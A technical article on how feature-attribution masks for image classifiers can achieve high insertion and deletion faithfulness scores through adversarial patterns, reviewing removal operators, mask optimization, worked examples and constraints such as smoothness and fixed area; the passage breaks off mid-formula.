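# How attribution methods game removal-based faithfulness scores

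## What a removal-based score measures and what it assumes

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A method takes a model and one input and gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. Together, these scores are called an attribution. With images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, begin with a photograph of several sheep. An image classifier, here a neural network that gives a probability to each of a list of object classes, detects a cow in it. Their heat map for the class "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suspect that the network saw few black sheep in training.

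An attribution is worth having only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it identifies what the model relied on for this input, whether or not that looks sensible to a person. For example, a classifier might recognize cars partly by the road beneath them. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that checking the attribution against a hand-drawn box around the car would then penalize it for correctly highlighting the road.

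There is no independent record of what a large network relied on, so researchers test attributions by experiment. They delete the features that the attribution ranks highly, or keep only those, and see how the prediction changes. A removal-based score is any faithfulness score computed from the model's output after such a removal. It requires more runs of the model but no human annotation. Methods can game it by selecting features that the model hardly used but that still produce an excellent score.

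### Masks and removal operators

A mask is a vector $m$ with one entry per feature, 1 for keep and 0 for remove. Some methods also allow values in between, which fade a feature without removing it. Most models cannot accept an input with holes in it, so something has to stand where the removed features were. The rule for what goes there is the removal operator, written $\Phi(x, m)$ for an input $x$. The simplest operator fills the holes with fixed values $b$, such as black, grey or an average colour:

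$$\Phi(x,m)_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\, b_i$$

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used this operator as well as random noise and a blur. Another option is a mask token, a special symbol that no real feature takes as its value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 explanation methods and found 14 ways of removing a feature. Those that need more computation fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, average the output over many possible fillings, or train a separate model for each set of remaining features.

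Covert and colleagues also say that after removal, the output should depend only on the kept features, so two inputs that agree on those features must produce the same output. Blurring does not meet this condition. A mountain is large and smooth enough to remain visible after blurring, so the model can still respond to it.

The choice of operator can decide which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for a linear model, whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Setting feature $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value, from the output, so methods that rank features by that product score best. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, which doesn't depend on $x_i$, so methods that rank by the weights alone score best. Picard and colleagues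 also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, by how fast the output fell as they removed the top-ranked pixels. The order of the methods changed from one operator to the next.

### Insertion and deletion curves

The most widely used removal-based scores come from two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. For the insertion curve:

1. Sort the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
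2. Start from an input with every feature removed.
3. Restore the top-ranked feature, run the model and record its output for the class in question.
4. Restore the next feature, record again, and carry on until the input is whole.

For the deletion curve, experimenters start with the intact input and remove the top-ranked features first, following the same order as for the insertion curve. If the attribution is faithful, the insertion curve should rise early and the deletion curve should fall early. With images, experimenters add or remove many pixels at each step to save time.

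The area under the curve (AUC) turns each curve into one number. Write $f_c$ for the model's output for class $c$, and $m^{(i)}$ for the mask that keeps only the $i$ top-ranked of $d$ features. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define the insertion area as the mean over the steps, and the deletion area can take the same form:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_c\big(\Phi(x, m^{(i)})\big) \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_c\big(\Phi(x, 1-m^{(i)})\big)$$

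A higher AUC is better for insertion, and a lower AUC is better for deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues report results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their own method has an insertion AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM, an older method that uses the network's gradients. The deletion AUCs are 0.108 for their method and 0.123 for Grad-CAM.

These formulas use only the order of the attribution scores, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) stress in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. Scores of 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give exactly the same AUC as scores of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, although a reader would take the first set to mean that only one feature mattered and the second to mean that all four mattered about equally.

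The insertion and deletion curves usually use different operators. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues add pixels to a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the outline of the inserted region can affect the prediction. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch "balloon". For deletion, they set the removed pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring barely lowers the prediction.

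Both curves are still used, and not only for photographs. *READ* (2026), on attribution for video models, summarizes each method by its insertion AUC minus its deletion AUC, under two operators. One fills removed regions with the average of the clip, and the other drops them from the sequence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies perturbation curves to language models, on the stated premise that removing highly attributed parts of the input should make the original output less likely. Text researchers often use a single removal step, measuring the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words ("comprehensiveness") or after keeping only those words ("sufficiency"). These measures correspond to single points on the deletion and insertion curves.

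A small invented example shows what the number leaves open. An input has four features, and the model's output for the whole input is 0.9. Two attribution methods rank the features differently, and insertion gives these outputs:

| Features restored | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Ranking B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9125 |

Both rows end at 0.9 because the input is whole by then. B scores 0.1375 higher, and 0.1 of that comes from the first step, because B's top feature raises the model's output even when it is alone on an empty background. The model may also rely on that feature in the whole input, or the feature may be like the oval patch, which raises the output on a blank canvas but does nothing among its usual surroundings. B's score is 0.9125 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which is true.

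If B's first feature is the one A ranks last, A's row already contains a more useful comparison. The output is 0.9 with or without that feature. This seems to count against B, but it isn't quite decisive, because the model may have used the feature even though the other three held enough evidence to replace it.

### Searching for a mask that scores well

The curves grade a ranking that some method has already produced. A method can also search directly for a mask with the desired effect on the output and present that mask as the explanation. Fong and Vedaldi set this up as two games. In the preservation game, the goal is a small kept region that holds the prediction up:

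$$\max_m \; f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) - \lambda\,|m|$$

In the deletion game, the goal is a small removed region that brings the prediction down:

$$\min_m \; f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) + \lambda\,|1-m|$$

Here $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries, so $|1-m|$ measures how much the mask removes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per feature. Without this penalty, a mask could easily preserve a prediction by keeping every feature, or destroy it by removing every feature. Covert and colleagues list several variants. Some methods fix the number of kept features and maximize the output. Others find the smallest region that reaches a minimum output. Others reward a mask for selecting features that preserve the prediction when kept and destroy it when removed.

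In the four-feature example with $\lambda = 0.1$, keeping only B's first feature is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the preservation game. Keeping A's top two is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and keeping the whole input is worth 0.5. The objective therefore favours the single feature that triggers the model on its own, which came first in ranking B only by accident, over every other mask in the table.

Four features allow only 16 masks, few enough to try them all. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features and $2^{50176}$ masks, so most methods let the mask's entries vary continuously between 0 and 1 and optimize them by gradient descent. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments, each in a direction that improves the objective. Fong and Vedaldi run 300 of these steps from scratch for each image.

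An *amortized explainer* avoids that repeated cost. It is a network that learns from a whole dataset and afterwards outputs a mask for any input in a single pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe the usual arrangement of two networks. The *selector* takes the full input and outputs a mask, or a probability of keeping each feature from which a mask can be drawn. The *predictor* takes the masked input and outputs a probability for each label. When both networks train together, training maximizes

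$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_{\text{sel}}(m\mid x)}\Big[\log q_{\text{pred}}\big(y \mid \Phi(x,m)\big) - \lambda\,|m|\Big]$$

where $y$ is the label, $q_{\text{sel}}$ is the selector's distribution over masks and $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictor's distribution over labels. This is the preservation objective again, averaged over a dataset, with the log-probability of the label in place of $f_c$. Each training step draws a mask, applies it, and adjusts the networks so that the label becomes more probable and the mask smaller. The predictor can also be the original model with its weights frozen, in which case only the selector learns.

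A per-input optimizer can exploit only how a fixed model responds to one image. A selector, however, trains on thousands of labelled examples, so its feature choices can develop regular patterns, which a predictor trained alongside it can also learn.

### From a high score to a faithful attribution

Call the model whose predictions on masked inputs produce the score the *evaluator*. It may be the original model or one that researchers trained for the purpose. The usual inference is that the evaluator's output stayed high when only these features remained, or fell when they went, and therefore the original model relied on these features in the original input. That inference needs two assumptions:

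1. The evaluator's response to a masked input reflects how the model treated the intact one.
2. The mask carries no information about the label beyond the feature values it reveals.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption about the evaluator. A photograph that is mostly grey, with a few patches of detail, is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a model extrapolates on such inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the attribution predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of altering the input, and that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way.

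Insertion is more exposed than deletion to out-of-distribution images because it starts from a fully blanked image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the area under the insertion curve comes from images far outside the training distribution, while 80% of the area under the deletion curve comes from images that are not. They also found that the classifier confidently predicts some class for most of the fully blanked images they tried. Among the common removal operators they compared, those that kept images closer to the training distribution also removed less information, so choosing a gentler one did not avoid the problem.

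When this assumption fails, the mask can be an *adversarial mask*, which changes the output through the pattern it creates rather than by keeping or removing the evidence the model used. The oval patch is a mild example that arises by accident, but an optimizer actively searches for such masks.

A less obvious assumption is that the mask adds no information about the label beyond the revealed values. A person who saw those values, but knew nothing about how the selector picks features, should in principle be able to predict the label as well as the evaluator does. Requiring that hidden values not affect the output doesn't guarantee this, because that condition takes the set of kept features as given. A selector chooses the set after processing the whole input, so its choice can depend on the values that the mask then hides. When the evaluator does better than the person could because the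 pattern of selected features reveals the label, the failure is called *encoding*. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe the symptom as scores better than the revealed values appear to allow.

Choosing an evaluator often means choosing which assumption might fail. Jethani and colleagues object to using the original model with simple masking because the masked inputs are unlike those it was trained on. A predictor trained jointly with the selector does see masked inputs in training, but it can learn to predict the label from which features the selector keeps. It is also a different model, so its success shows that the label can be predicted from the masked input, not that the original model predicted it that way. Using a frozen original model tests the right network and prevents it from learning such a code. However,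 that model can still respond to patterns that no photograph would contain, and a search with access to its gradients is well suited to finding them.

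## Optimizing a mask against a classifier, and why it finds meaningless patterns

Fong and Vedaldi introduced their per-image mask search in a 2017 paper that also showed masks where the search had failed. The classifier was GoogLeNet, an image network whose weights stayed frozen. Their deletion game minimizes $f_c(\Phi(x,m)) + \lambda\,|1-m|$, so a deletion helps only if it lowers the classifier's output by more than it raises the second term, which penalizes deleting more of the image.

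Ideally, that term would count deleted pixels, but mask entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it adds up the removed fractions instead. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes this substitution, which makes very faint masks possible.

### Gradient descent on the mask

The search repeats a short loop:

1. Apply the current mask to the image and run the classifier on the result.
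2. Compute how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel of this masked image.
3. Convert that into a gradient for each mask entry, and move every entry a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Cut off any value below 0 or above 1, and start again.

When the operator fills removed pixels with fixed values $b$, the gradient for entry $i$ is

$$(x_i - b_i)\,g_i - \lambda$$

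where $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $i$ of the masked image. The optimizer fades pixel $i$ further whenever $(x_i - b_i)\,g_i$ is larger than $\lambda$. Any pixel in the picture can meet that condition, whether or not it belongs to the object. And once the mask has changed the picture noticeably, the gradients describe how the classifier behaves on an image that the optimizer has built, which may have little to do with how it treated the photograph.

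Fong and Vedaldi show this with two photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly and with high confidence before masking, but did not recognize afterward. On a photograph of a cup, the mask drew highly structured swirls along the rim. The other photograph shows a maypole, according to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022). Its mask put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole uncovered, though a mask over the pole would have been a sensible explanation. Both masks succeeded by the standard of the deletion game, since they lowered the output and satisfied the sparsity term.

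Fong and Vedaldi trace these artifacts to the training data. A network learns from natural photographs, which almost never include images like the marked sky, so training doesn't determine how it should respond to one. They wanted to describe the classifier under normal operating conditions, but an objective like the one above is, in their words, "strongly attracted" to such artifacts.

A strange-looking mask can also reveal a cue the classifier really uses. For a photograph of chocolate sauce, their mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they edited the photograph by hand, hiding the spoon suppressed the class more than hiding the jar did. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce appear to contain more spoons than jars. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a similar case, in which optimized masks for a COVID-19 chest X-ray classifier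 sometimes settled on printed characters in the corner of the image. The classifier still predicted COVID-19 when shown only the character and a blurred chest. In both cases, the researchers confirmed the cue with a simple edit that hadn't been optimized pixel by pixel. This is a reasonable test for any mask, and a mask whose effect depends on the exact arrangement of its marks would probably fail it.

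### Constant colours, noise and blur

Constant colours and noise are more prone to these artifacts than blur is. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to the sharp colour contrasts that both allow, and the factor $x_i - b_i$ in the gradient shows why contrast matters. A patch of clear sky is nearly uniform, so blurring barely changes it, $x_i - b_i$ is close to zero, and the mask has little effect there whatever values it takes. If the replacement is a contrasting constant colour, the mask can recolour one pixel and leave its neighbour unchanged, which lets it draw edges of any shape in the same patch.

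Noise gives each pixel its own random replacement value. If those values stay the same between steps, the optimizer can let through the ones that happen to help and block the rest. Redrawing them at every step removes most of that advantage, so noise can also serve as a precaution. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, replaced removed regions with a blurred copy half the time and with a random colour plus fresh noise otherwise, so that their method could not adapt to any one kind of replacement.

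Blur is safer in this respect but removes less of the evidence, and every replacement adds something to the image. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, the classifier may treat a region filled with plain green as grass, which raises the probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes.

### Training a network to produce the masks

Dabkowski and Gal, working in parallel with Fong and Vedaldi, trained an amortized explainer, with the frozen original classifier as the evaluator. Their network receives an image and the class to explain. Training adjusts its weights to minimize

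$$-\log f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) + \alpha\, f_c\big(\Phi(x,1-m)\big)^{\beta} + \lambda\,\bar m$$

plus a smoothness penalty. The first two terms combine the preservation and deletion games, and the third penalizes $\bar m$, the average mask entry. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for ImageNet. A power below 1 gets steeper as the probability approaches zero, so the optimizer keeps pushing after the classifier has already lost most of its confidence.

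They trained one such network for each of three classifiers, on 250,000 photographs, and the finished networks could process more than a hundred images per second.

They also took a photograph that a classifier confidently labelled "tabby cat" and multiplied it by an adversarial mask. People can barely tell the result from the original, but the classifier no longer recognizes a tabby cat in it. The mask is worthless as an explanation because the cat is still in full view.

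Dabkowski and Gal present this as a danger of the objective rather than a typical output of their network. They concede that a masking network could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks, but argue that it has difficulty doing so in practice. A search on a single image can fit its every quirk, whereas a network has to use the same weights for thousands of images, and its architecture makes some patterns easier to produce than others.

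*Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) tested a masking network with fewer precautions. The network was trained to remove pixels so that a frozen ResNet50 became as uncertain as possible about what was left. Training penalized the mask's size but not its roughness, and the resulting masks were adversarial. Using an amortized explainer is therefore not enough to avoid the problem, and Dabkowski and Gal's masks were probably cleaner in good part because of their other precautions.

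Żołna and colleagues showed the masked photographs to many other classifiers, including twenty ResNet50 networks trained from different random starting points, and most of these failed too. Someone checking the masks with a second network would therefore have concluded that the evidence was gone. But when the researchers ran a simple inpainting algorithm, which fills each hole from the pixels around it, accuracy rose sharply. The deletions were scattered so that enough of the object survived between them to reconstruct it. When the researchers instead kept training the classifier on masked images alongside the masking network, inpainting brought no such recovery.

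Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared objectives for masking networks of this kind in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. With a frozen classifier, the objectives that scored only the image left after removal did extremely poorly. An objective that scored only the kept region did about as well with a frozen classifier as with one that continued to train. Phang et al. judged the masks mainly by how well they located objects that people had outlined. A faithful attribution can fail that test, so this is weaker evidence than the inpainting result, but it is consistent with the other findings that a mask can disrupt a prediction without covering what the prediction depends on.

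A deletion mask may need to cover very little of an object to lower a classifier's confidence. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) used a modified gradient to optimize a mask for a photograph of a daddy longlegs, a creature with very long, thin legs. When they added random noise to the image during the search, the mask covered the legs completely. Without the noise, the mask seems only to have broken each leg somewhere, which was enough to lower the classifier's confidence. The leg fragments under such a mask are on the object and did affect the output, but shown alone they are poor evidence for the class.

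### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to change a classifier's output. One way to find one is to search for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; f_c(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where the second term keeps the perturbation small. Qi and colleagues and *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* both point out how closely mask optimization resembles this problem. For an operator with fixed replacement values the resemblance is exact up to some restrictions, because the masked image is itself the original plus a perturbation:

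$$\Phi(x,m) = x + \delta, \qquad \delta_i = -(1-m_i)(x_i - b_i)$$

Unlike an ordinary adversarial search, a mask can move each pixel only towards its replacement value and no further than that value. It usually moves all three colour channels of a pixel by the same fraction, and the penalty adds up the fractions removed instead of squared changes. But a mask for an image of 224 by 224 pixels still has 50,176 adjustable numbers, and the optimizer sets them with the same gradients an attacker would use.

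Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the restrictions do little to prevent meaningless patterns. They picked 1,000 photographs for which a classifier gave the true class a probability of at least 0.995. For each photograph, they optimized a mask to "explain" the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, which was visibly absent. The mask had a separate value for each colour channel of each pixel. It started at zero everywhere, which gave a plain grey image, and could only restore parts of the original photograph. On all four networks tested, the optimizer found masks that made the classifier predict the absent class for 100% of the photographs. One mask turned a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, into an image that the classifier labelled a limousine with probability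 1.

Wagner and colleagues dropped the sparsity term for this test to make the search easier. The 100% therefore measures what a mask *can* do, and a penalized search will succeed less often. But the penalty can also encourage the search to create artificial features. When they optimized a mask for the agama itself, the unprotected optimizer returned a much sparser mask than a version that prevented the search from creating new features. They suspect that it added artificial structure because that let it reach the same output with fewer pixels, which the preservation game rewards.

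Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, obtained similar results using masks with one value per pixel and a smoothness penalty. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. A classifier gave one picture of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A mask optimized for "bird" had an insertion AUC of about 0.90, but a mask optimized for "frog" on the same picture reached 0.71. The high score for a frog that isn't there makes the high score for the bird less convincing. Some wrong labels are much harder to support than others. For a picture of a ship, the mask for "cat" reached only 0.18. Gupta and colleagues argue that we can't infer that the pixels a mask keeps caused the output just because the output is preserved, since the positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry a signal.

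The number of free values matters as well. Qi and colleagues ran their deletion search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without the term that penalizes ragged masks, and scored the results on both curves:

| Mask size | Penalty on ragged masks | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | Yes | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| 28 × 28 | No | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
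| 224 × 224 | Yes | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| 224 × 224 | No | 0.0308 | 0.3712 |

Dropping the penalty produced ragged masks with better deletion scores at both sizes. Their insertion scores were worse, which shows that the pixels they selected supported the class less well. The insertion score fell by about 0.05 with 784 free values and by about 0.15 with 50,176. Finer masks tend to have lower insertion scores anyway, because each step restores less context, but these drops are between masks of the same size.

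Qi and colleagues conclude that a good insertion score indicates a non-adversarial mask. This is reasonable for masks optimized only for deletion, because they were not optimized for the insertion test. A good insertion score gives much less assurance when the mask was optimized to keep the class score high with only the selected region visible. Wagner and colleagues' limousine is a region of this kind and would also score well on insertion.

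The argument is not limited to old networks such as VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. It needs a model that supplies gradients, a mask with many free values, and masked inputs that the model's training did not cover. Researchers still optimize removal scores directly. Møller and colleagues optimize the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion curve and then examines the hidden computation behind the score.

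### A linear example

A mask can be misleading even when the classifier is linear rather than a deep network, as Gupta and colleagues point out. An invented numerical example shows how misleading it can be. An image has 100 by 100 pixels, and the classifier's score for "dog" is the sum of one contribution per pixel. A positive score means "dog", and a removed pixel contributes nothing.

The dog covers 400 pixels, and each adds 0.02, for a total of 8. The other 9,600 pixels are background. Half of them add 0.01 each and the other half subtract 0.01 each, so the background as a whole adds 0. These are the scores under several masks:

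| Pixels kept | Number kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 10,000 | 8 |
| The dog | 400 | 8 |
| The whole background | 9,600 | 0 |
| 1,000 positive background pixels | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 negative background pixels | 1,000 | −10 |
| The dog and every positive background pixel | 5,200 | 56 |

A mask that keeps 1,000 positive background pixels and no part of the dog scores 10, more than the intact image. In the full photograph, negative pixels cancel the positive ones, but the mask hides the negative ones. The high score comes from selecting pixels by sign. A random choice of 1,000 background pixels would have an expected score of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a score of 10 is more than thirty standard deviations away. Random selection would almost never produce such a mask, but an optimizer with access to the sign of every contribution finds it immediately.

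The mask is accurate in one sense. Because the model is linear, each of the 1,000 pixels adds 0.01 to the score in both the intact and masked images, so an attribution that gave each of them 0.01 would be correct. The pixels even pass a deletion test, since removing them from the intact image lowers the score from 8 to −2 and reverses the decision.

These pixels are still not the reason for the prediction. If they were, the prediction would depend on the background, but blanking out the entire background leaves the score at 8, while blanking out the dog lowers it to 0. Nothing distinguishes the 1,000 pixels from the other 3,800 positive ones, either. One could choose four separate sets of 1,000, each with a score of 10 and an equal claim to be the reason, and together they would account for 40 points of a score that is only 8. The same method could also select 1,000 negative pixels that score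 −10, which is stronger evidence against "dog" than the intact image gives for it. Each pixel's contribution is real, but the mask keeps contributions of one sign and leaves out the opposite ones that cancel them in the full image.

An optimizer would not choose this mask. A dog pixel adds twice as much as a background pixel and incurs the same penalty, so in the preservation game the optimizer selects dog pixels first. If the penalty $\lambda$ is between 0.01 and 0.02, it keeps only the dog. If the penalty is 0.005, every positive pixel adds more than the penalty subtracts, and the best mask is the last one in the table. That mask contains the dog, but twelve out of every thirteen pixels it keeps are background.

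A well-chosen penalty works here only because the dog's pixels are individually stronger than the background's. If the same total of 8 came from 1,600 dog pixels adding 0.005 each, every positive background pixel would add more than any dog pixel, and no value of $\lambda$ could select the dog without the background. The evidence that decides a prediction need not be concentrated in the strongest individual pixels.

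The deletion game has the same weakness, and the changes to the image can be almost invisible. In the original example, the 4,800 positive background pixels together contribute 48 to the score. Moving each of them one sixth of the way to its replacement value, while leaving the dog untouched, removes 8 and lowers the score to 0. The sparsity term penalizes this as much as deleting 800 of those pixels outright, whereas a penalty on the number of altered pixels would count all 4,800. Many small changes with the right sign can add up in this way, so a mask can suppress a "tabby cat" score while the cat remains clearly visible.

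In the linear model, hiding one pixel never changes what another contributes, so a mask can only select from existing contributions. In a deep network, a pixel's effect depends on its neighbours. The boundary between kept and removed pixels can form an edge or texture that was not in the photograph, and the classifier responds to that too. The marks in the sky above the maypole were of this kind. They lowered the output even though the original sky contained nothing for the classifier to rely on.

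## Constraining the mask, and what the constraints cost

An optimizer can draw marks in an empty sky because it can set each mask value independently of its neighbours. Fong and Vedaldi took away much of that freedom. Their full deletion objective optimizes a small mask $\bar m$, which a function $U$ enlarges to the size of the image:

$$\min_{\bar m}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x_\tau,\, U(\bar m))\big)\Big] + \lambda_1\,|1-\bar m| + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla \bar m_u\|^{\beta}$$

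Here $x_\tau$ is the image shifted randomly by a few pixels, and $\nabla \bar m_u$ is the change in mask value between position $u$ and its neighbours. The last term is a total-variation penalty.

### Coarse, smooth and shifted masks

For GoogLeNet, the small mask had 28 by 28 values, which Fong and Vedaldi enlarged eightfold and blurred. This keeps the mask from picking out every positive background pixel, as the best mask did for the dog classifier in the previous section. Each dog pixel there added 0.02, each background pixel added or subtracted 0.01, and the penalty of 0.005 per pixel was too small to exclude the positive ones.

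Suppose instead that the mask must use a single value for each block of 5 by 5 pixels, that the dog fills exactly 16 blocks, and that the signs of the background pixels' contributions are random. Each dog block adds 0.5 to the score and incurs a penalty of 0.125. In a background block, most contributions cancel, and the total exceeds the penalty only if at least 19 of the 25 pixels contribute positively. That happens in about 0.7% of background blocks, so the best mask keeps the dog and roughly three of the 384 background blocks. Blocks also help in the harder case, where 1,600 dog pixels add only 0.005 each and no penalty could isolate them if the mask set each pixel separately. With a penalty just under 0.005 per pixel, the best block mask keeps all 64 dog blocks and two or three others.

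The constraints make the mask lose thin evidence. When a one-pixel-wide line crosses a background block, its five pixels add 0.1 at the dog's rate, which is less than the penalty for the block. About three times in four, the other 20 pixels don't make up the difference, so the optimizer drops the block.

The total-variation penalty discourages scattered masks in a similar way. With $\beta = 1$ and changes counted separately in each direction, 400 isolated pixels have 1,600 changes in value around them, while a solid square of 20 by 20 has 80. A line one pixel wide and 400 long has 802, so a thin shape such as a spider's leg incurs about ten times the penalty of a square with the same area. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta$ to 3, which also favours gradual changes. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.01. The resulting masks fade out at their edges, which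 makes it harder to tell exactly which pixels they keep.

The random shift of 0 to 3 pixels makes patterns less useful if they work only when their marks line up with particular edges in the photograph. It hardly affects a mask that covers a whole object, but a mask that covers a fine detail may no longer cover it after the shift.

The last of these precautions is to use a blurred copy of the photograph as the reference image. The mask then controls how strongly each position is blurred:

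$$\Phi(x,m)_u = \big(g_{\sigma(1-m_u)} * x\big)_u$$

where $g_s * x$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of width $s$, and $\sigma$ is the maximum width, 10 pixels in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a mask which only adds blur has difficulty creating the fine patterns that classifiers respond to strongly. They still recommend a smoothness penalty or a low-resolution mask, because artifacts can occur even with blur.

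Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their constrained masks still depended on an exact pattern. They blurred the finished masks further, used a threshold to set every value to 0 or 1, and then used the masks to replace parts of 5,000 photographs with blur, a constant colour or noise. The class score fell quickly with all three replacements, although they had optimized the masks for only one. This is good evidence that the masks had found regions and not just patterns. However, the method did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the two penalties.

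*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) compares constrained and unconstrained masks on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a "hallucination score" that measures artificial edges. Unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high scores, and Fong and colleagues' smooth masks had scores close to zero. The paper's own method, ShearletX, masks the components of a transform that describes an image by its edges at different scales and directions. It keeps finer detail than smooth masks do, but its hallucination scores were moderately higher than theirs. The unconstrained masks scored best on one of the paper's measures of how concisely a mask preserves the prediction, but the paper disqualifies them because of their artificial edges.

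Smoothing is also common in methods that don't use gradients. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) smooths randomly sampled masks because changing adjacent pixels together is more likely to remove a whole local pattern. The paper describes smoothing as a trade-off between the usefulness and correctness of the explanation, and recommends it only for inputs with many features, such as high-resolution images.

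### Fixing the area of the mask

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance a class score against an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that different weights produce different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. They fix the area instead, as a fraction $a$ of the image's $d$ pixels, and search only within a set $\mathcal{M}$ of smooth masks:

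$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; |m| = a d}{\arg\max}\; f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big)$$

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a target list $r_a$ of $(1-a)d$ zeros followed by $ad$ ones. The search subtracts $\lambda\,\|\text{sort}(m) - r_a\|^2$ from the score, with $\lambda$ as large as the computation can handle. This also pushes every value towards 0 or 1, which constraining only the sum of the values would not do.

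Ordinary blurring would lower the mask's peaks, so a fully kept pixel would no longer be fully kept. Fong and colleagues therefore build the smooth masks with a maximum:

$$m_u = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m_v$$

The kernel $k$ is a smooth bump with height 1 at its centre. Each point of the small mask becomes a soft disc, and the full mask takes the value of the highest disc at each position. Such a mask provably can't change faster across the image than $k$ does. This construction therefore rules out fine patterns, which a penalty would only discourage. In practice, a smooth approximation replaces the maximum because it gives the optimizer more informative gradients.

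"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" repeats the search for the highest-scoring mask at areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and reports the smallest area whose mask scores at least as high as the intact image. The paper calls this mask extremal, meaning that no smaller mask would reach the same score. That holds only among smooth masks, and only if gradient descent found the best mask at each area. A mask free to select individual pixels may reach the same score with far fewer of them.

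Fong and colleagues also found that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the extremal area. But for a photograph of a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Smoothness prevents pixel-level patterns, but a smooth mask can still leave out regions that lower the class score.

### Preventing the mask from creating new features

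Wagner and colleagues wanted masks with pixel-level detail, so they restricted how the network could respond and left the shape of the mask free. Their method is called FGVis. It treats each unit inside the network as an indicator of some feature, such as an edge or an object part, at one place in the image. A mask may weaken the features that the network detected in the original photograph, but it may not create new ones. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, the rule is

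$$b_i^- \le h_i\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) \le b_i^+, \qquad b_i^- = \min(0, h_i(x)), \quad b_i^+ = \max(0, h_i(x))$$

Many networks use units whose activation is never negative. In those networks, a unit whose activation was zero on the photograph has to stay at zero, and an active unit can't exceed its original level.

Wagner and colleagues apply the rule when they compute gradients. These computations run backwards from the output to the pixels, and at each unit they replace the incoming gradient $\bar\gamma_i$ with

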